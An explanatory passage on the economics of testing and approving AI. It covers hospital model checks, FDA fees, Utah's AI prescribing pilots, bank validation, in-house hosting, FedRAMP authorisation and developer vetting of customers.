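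A model that is equally accurate in two hospitals can be much less useful in one of them. Suppose it catches 80% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm for 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 100 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis, it gives 80 correct alarms and 90 false ones, so 47% are correct. In a hospital where only 20 of every 1,000 have sepsis, it gives 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14% are correct and nurses might soon ignore them.

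Legal permission to use AI can be just as specific. Utah lets companies test AI under agreements that relax a state rule for a limited time. Each agreement covers one company, one product and one set of tasks, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The organisation or professional using the AI generally remains responsible for what happens. In Utah's prescribing pilots, for example, every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence.

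Three parties therefore pay for testing. Suppose a company builds a diagnostic product on a general-purpose model and sells it to 200 hospitals. The first amount below is roughly the price of the whole-company audit described earlier, and the others are illustrative.

| Who pays | What they check | Cost | Cost per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the general model | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | $3 million, spread over 100 products | $150 |
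| Maker of the medical product | Accuracy for the medical use, and approval | $2 million | $10,000 |
| Each hospital | Performance on its own patients | $50,000 | $50,000 |

The 200 hospitals together spend $10 million on local checks, five times what the developer spends on testing before release. Doubling the developer's cost would add only $150 per hospital, so in this example making local checks cheaper would increase adoption far more than making testing before release cheaper.

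### What it costs to sell medical AI

In the United States, much of the software that diagnoses or treats patients counts as a medical device under FDA rules. The evidence the FDA requires depends on the risk and on whether a similar product is already on sale. The fees below, from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*, apply from October 2026 to September 2027.

| Route | What the company has to show | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
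|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | A new kind of product with low or moderate risk is reasonably safe and effective | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | A high-risk product is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Companies with yearly sales of $100 million or less can get the lower small-business fees. Most device companies also owe $13,785 a year to register each establishment, almost twice the small-business fee for a 510(k). The FDA can waive the registration fee for a small company in financial hardship, but not in its first year.

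Gathering the evidence often costs more than the fee. Suppose 15 doctors each read 300 scans twice, once with the AI and once without, and take five minutes per reading. At $200 an hour, those 750 hours of work cost $150,000, about five times the standard 510(k) fee and 21 times the small-business fee.

Approval costs do not appear to limit the medical device market to large vendors. In fiscal year 2025, small vendors made up 51% of the companies submitting 510(k)s and 81% of those submitting De Novo requests, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. These figures cover all devices, not just AI, and leave out companies that gave up before applying.

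Approval can also help an unknown company, because a hospital can rely on the FDA's decision for part of its own check. If approval costs $2 million and each hospital brings in a profit of $20,000 a year, the company recovers the cost in three years with 34 hospitals. Without approval, it might have no hospital customers. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that weak outside scrutiny inhibits the confident use of AI where the stakes are high.

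In the EU, most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients already needs a certificate from a notified body under medical device law. The AI Act's high-risk rules, whose estimated costs appear earlier, will apply to these products from August 2028. They also give deployers duties such as human oversight and monitoring. The Standing Committee of European Doctors has warned that changes to medical device law could stop the Act's safeguards from applying to these products (Niestadt, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Manufacturers would then have fewer requirements to meet, but hospitals might have to do more checking themselves.

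### Which hospitals check their models

The best evidence on how often hospitals check AI models locally comes from a 2023 national survey of 2,425 American hospitals. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate such things as a patient's risk of falling or missing an appointment. Of those hospitals, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on local data and 44% had checked them for bias, such as more frequent false alarms for one racial group. Hospitals were more likely to check if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or built their own models.

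Nong worries that poorer hospitals end up with the least suitable products. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) quotes her as saying that rural hospitals and others with fewer resources buy models "off the shelf". These models may have been designed for very different patients.

A newer round of the same survey shows some improvement. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among those that did, the share that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% in a year, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. The table compares types of hospital in 2024. (Its last two columns appear to count hospitals that checked all or most of their models, since they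 are consistent with those totals.)

| Type of hospital | Use predictive AI | Users that check accuracy | Users that check for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% |

Small hospitals check the accuracy of their AI models almost as often as large ones, but independent hospitals do so far less often than hospitals that belong to a system. Cost sharing probably explains part of the gap between independent and system hospitals. If a system of 20 hospitals can use the results of one $50,000 check, each pays $2,500, while an independent hospital pays the full amount.

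Multiplying the columns shows that about 22% of independent hospitals use predictive AI without checking the accuracy of most of it, close to the 21% among system members. The main difference is that 63% of independent hospitals don't use predictive AI at all, compared with 14% of system members. The survey can't show how much of this difference is due to testing costs, since independent hospitals may also lack the money to buy the software or the staff to run it.

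Money alone would not let a very small hospital do a good check. To measure whether a model catches 80% of sepsis cases, with a margin of error of five percentage points, a hospital needs about:

*1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 246 cases*

A large hospital with 1,000 cases a year would have enough cases to test a model in three months. A hospital with 40 cases a year would need six years, and by then it would probably have replaced the model. Small hospitals could pool their data, but only if their patients are similar enough for the joint result to apply to each hospital.

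In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used AI got at least some of their models from the company that supplies their electronic records. Hospitals that buy records software from the market leader are more likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI (90% against 50%) and to check its accuracy (80% against 52%). This favours the largest vendor, although hospitals with more money may be more likely to choose that vendor.

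Hospitals have adopted AI fastest for administrative work, and American law doesn't regulate administrative software as a medical device. Among hospitals that use AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, while the share using it to recommend treatments rose by two percentage points. Avoiding approval costs may be one reason, but billing software also saves money directly, and its mistakes are less likely to hurt a patient.

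### How review costs fall in Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a year-long pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Adults answer questions and scan their faces with a phone, and the AI chooses from a short list of treatments. Human review becomes lighter in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes. The last column assumes that a review takes a physician five minutes, at $150 an hour.

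| Stage | Patients | Review | Cost per prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before it goes out | $25.00 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews each prescription afterwards | $12.50 |
| 3 | No number stated | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month | $1.25 |

In the third stage, physicians also review every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed to a human. The state's description also has a monthly sample, although ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports a weekly one. To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and the state's written approval.

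Nolla's subscriptions start at $4.99 a month. At the assumed rates, reviewing one prescription costs about as much as five months of a patient's subscription in the first stage but only a quarter of a month's in the third, so the business depends on reaching that last stage.

Other costs don't shrink in this way. The company must insure itself, file monthly and quarterly reports, and let patients consult a physician for free at any hour. If these duties cost $300,000 a year, they come to $25 a month per patient if the company has 1,000 patients and $1.25 if it has 20,000. Nolla would need about 5,000 subscribers just to pay for them. It would also have to seek permission again to expand to another disease or state.

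The early stages give only limited evidence of safety. If 500 patients use the service and none suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6% (3 ÷ 500) at 95% confidence. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where serious harm is unlikely anyway. A riskier drug would need far more reviewed cases, which would cost more.

Utah has made one AI pilot more expensive by requiring more physician checks. Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, currently for $4 each, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The state first planned to let the system send renewals without prior review after physicians had checked 250 in total, but it now requires 250 checks in each group of medicines. With ten groups, the cost of these checks, at $12.50 each, would rise from $3,125 to $31,250.

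Some doctors think the approach is still too loose. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, urges caution even about refills, and the Utah Medical Board has raised concerns about how physicians supervise the prescribing pilots. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system might also count as a medical device, which a state cannot exempt from federal review. If it needed a De Novo review at the small-business rate, the fee alone would equal what about 800 patients pay for a year's subscription.

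### Why banks struggle to validate a purchased model

Banks have relied on statistical models for decades, and in 2011 American supervisors set out how they expected banks to validate them. In validation, people who did not build the model examine its method and data, test whether it keeps working as conditions change, and compare its predictions with what happened. A bank has to validate the models it buys as well as those it builds. Chang and colleagues describe a similar division of work as best practice in finance, with front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each checking the models.

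Validation works well for a credit-scoring model. If the model predicts that 4% of 10,000 borrowers will default, the bank expects 400 defaults, and 700 would show that something is wrong. Validation is harder for a general-purpose model that summarises customers' complaints, because no later event shows whether a summary was right, so staff have to read and judge a sample of the summaries.

The bank also can't see how the developer trained a closed model or what data it used, so it has to rely on the developer's documents and on its own tests of the model's answers. American lenders must also give rejected loan applicants specific reasons, but a language model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced it.

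A single model may also need many validations. Suppose a large bank uses one model for 40 tasks, and checking each task takes 200 hours at $100 an hour. The first round costs $800,000. If the developer replaces the model and each task needs a third of the work again, the bank pays about $267,000 more. Developers replace models often, so a bank has good reason to skip some versions and stay on an older one as long as the developer offers it.

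Large banks pay much less per customer to test AI than small banks do. A $20,000 validation of a fraud-detection tool costs a fifth of a cent per customer at a bank with 10 million customers and $2 per customer at a bank with 10,000. The small bank may also have nobody who is both qualified to check the model and independent of the people who chose it. It can buy AI as part of its main banking software and use the supplier's test results, though it remains responsible for the outcome. It can also limit AI to tasks such as drafting letters, where an employee checks every result.

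### Running a model in-house

A bank or hospital that wants a stable model can download an open-weight one and run it on its own computers. The model then changes only when the organisation changes it, so each validation stays useful for longer. Confidential records also stay in-house, but the organisation has to run its own filters and monitoring.

Suppose a hospital has 500 employees who each use 20,000 tokens a day, 250 days a year. At $5 per million tokens, buying access to a model costs $12,500 a year. Running one in-house might take eight processors at $3 an hour each, or about $210,000 a year, plus $200,000 for staff, for a total about 33 times as high. The two options cost the same at 82 billion tokens a year, or 16,400 employees at the same rate of use, if the same processors can handle the load.

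In-house models are therefore mainly an option for large organisations, unless a small one values confidentiality highly. A small hospital could instead pay a cloud company to host a fixed version of an open-weight model. It would get most of the stability of an in-house model without buying hardware, but it would have to trust the cloud company with its records.

### Getting approval to sell to the US government

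Federal agencies are supposed to buy only cloud services that have passed a security review under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). The requirement covers AI models that agencies use over the internet. An outside assessor, usually hired by the provider, examines the service, and other agencies can reuse the result.

The cost before the recent reform is uncertain. Estimates that the GAO collected from agencies and providers ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because they counted costs differently. The GAO found little data on what they had actually spent.

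The reform, which began in 2025, relies more on automated checks and less on paperwork. Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year* (2025) reports the government's estimate that authorisation took about five weeks, compared with an average of more than a year in 2024. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because in July FedRAMP (2025) described "under five weeks" as the typical time for its own review, which comes after a provider has prepared its service and gone through an assessment. Still, the reform has clearly removed a bottleneck. By July, the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, had counted 114 authorisations in the fiscal year, more than double the number for the whole previous year (GSA, 2025).

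FedRAMP has given AI services priority since then. FedTech (2026) reports that the programme aimed to qualify some of them within two months. It is less clear whether the process has become cheaper. The programme proposed collecting cost figures from providers and assessors, according to the law firm Wiley's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*.

For a large vendor, a delay in approval can cost more than the authorisation itself. If a vendor expects a profit of $6 million a year from federal customers, getting approval in five weeks instead of a year is worth about $5.4 million, while the authorisation might cost $2 million. A start-up that expects a profit of $300,000 a year gains only about $270,000 from the faster decision and needs almost seven years to recover the same $2 million.

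Developers can avoid much of this cost by selling through a cloud company that already has approval. By 2025, agencies could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's government cloud and Anthropic's through Amazon's. Google had approval for its own Gemini models. This arrangement gives a few large cloud companies influence over which models agencies can easily buy.

A shared approval, like a shared audit, can still save money overall because agencies don't each have to pay for their own security review of the same service. The requirement also doesn't prevent all use of unapproved services, since nine agencies told GAO they were using services without authorisation.

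FedRAMP checks whether a service protects the government's data, but not whether a model gives correct advice about a pension or a visa, so an agency has to test that separately. A large department can hire specialists for this, but a small agency may have to rely on the vendor or on another agency's results.

### Models for vetted customers only

Some models never reach most hospitals and banks because the developer sells them only to customers it has vetted. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to a limited group that included JPMorgan Chase and several of the largest technology companies. Anthropic later paused general releases, which has a similar effect.

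Vetting adds a fixed cost for every customer. Suppose the developer spends $20,000 to check who a customer is, how secure its computers are and what it plans to do, and keeps half of its revenue after paying for computing. From a bank that spends $1 million a year, the developer keeps $500,000, which easily covers the check. The 500-employee hospital in the earlier example would spend $12,500, of which the developer would keep $6,250. The developer would lose money on the hospital in the first year and might turn it away even though it poses no danger.

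Small organisations can benefit from such a model without access to it. If a technology company uses it to find and repair a flaw in common software, every hospital that installs the update is safer. But there may be nobody looking for flaws in software that only a few hospitals use, and criminals may eventually get a similar model.

Developers could lower the cost by vetting a group of customers together. If 200 such hospitals bought access through their records supplier, they would bring in $1.25 million a year, enough to pay for a thorough check of the supplier and a simple check of each hospital. The hospitals would then depend on that supplier for both their records and access to the model.
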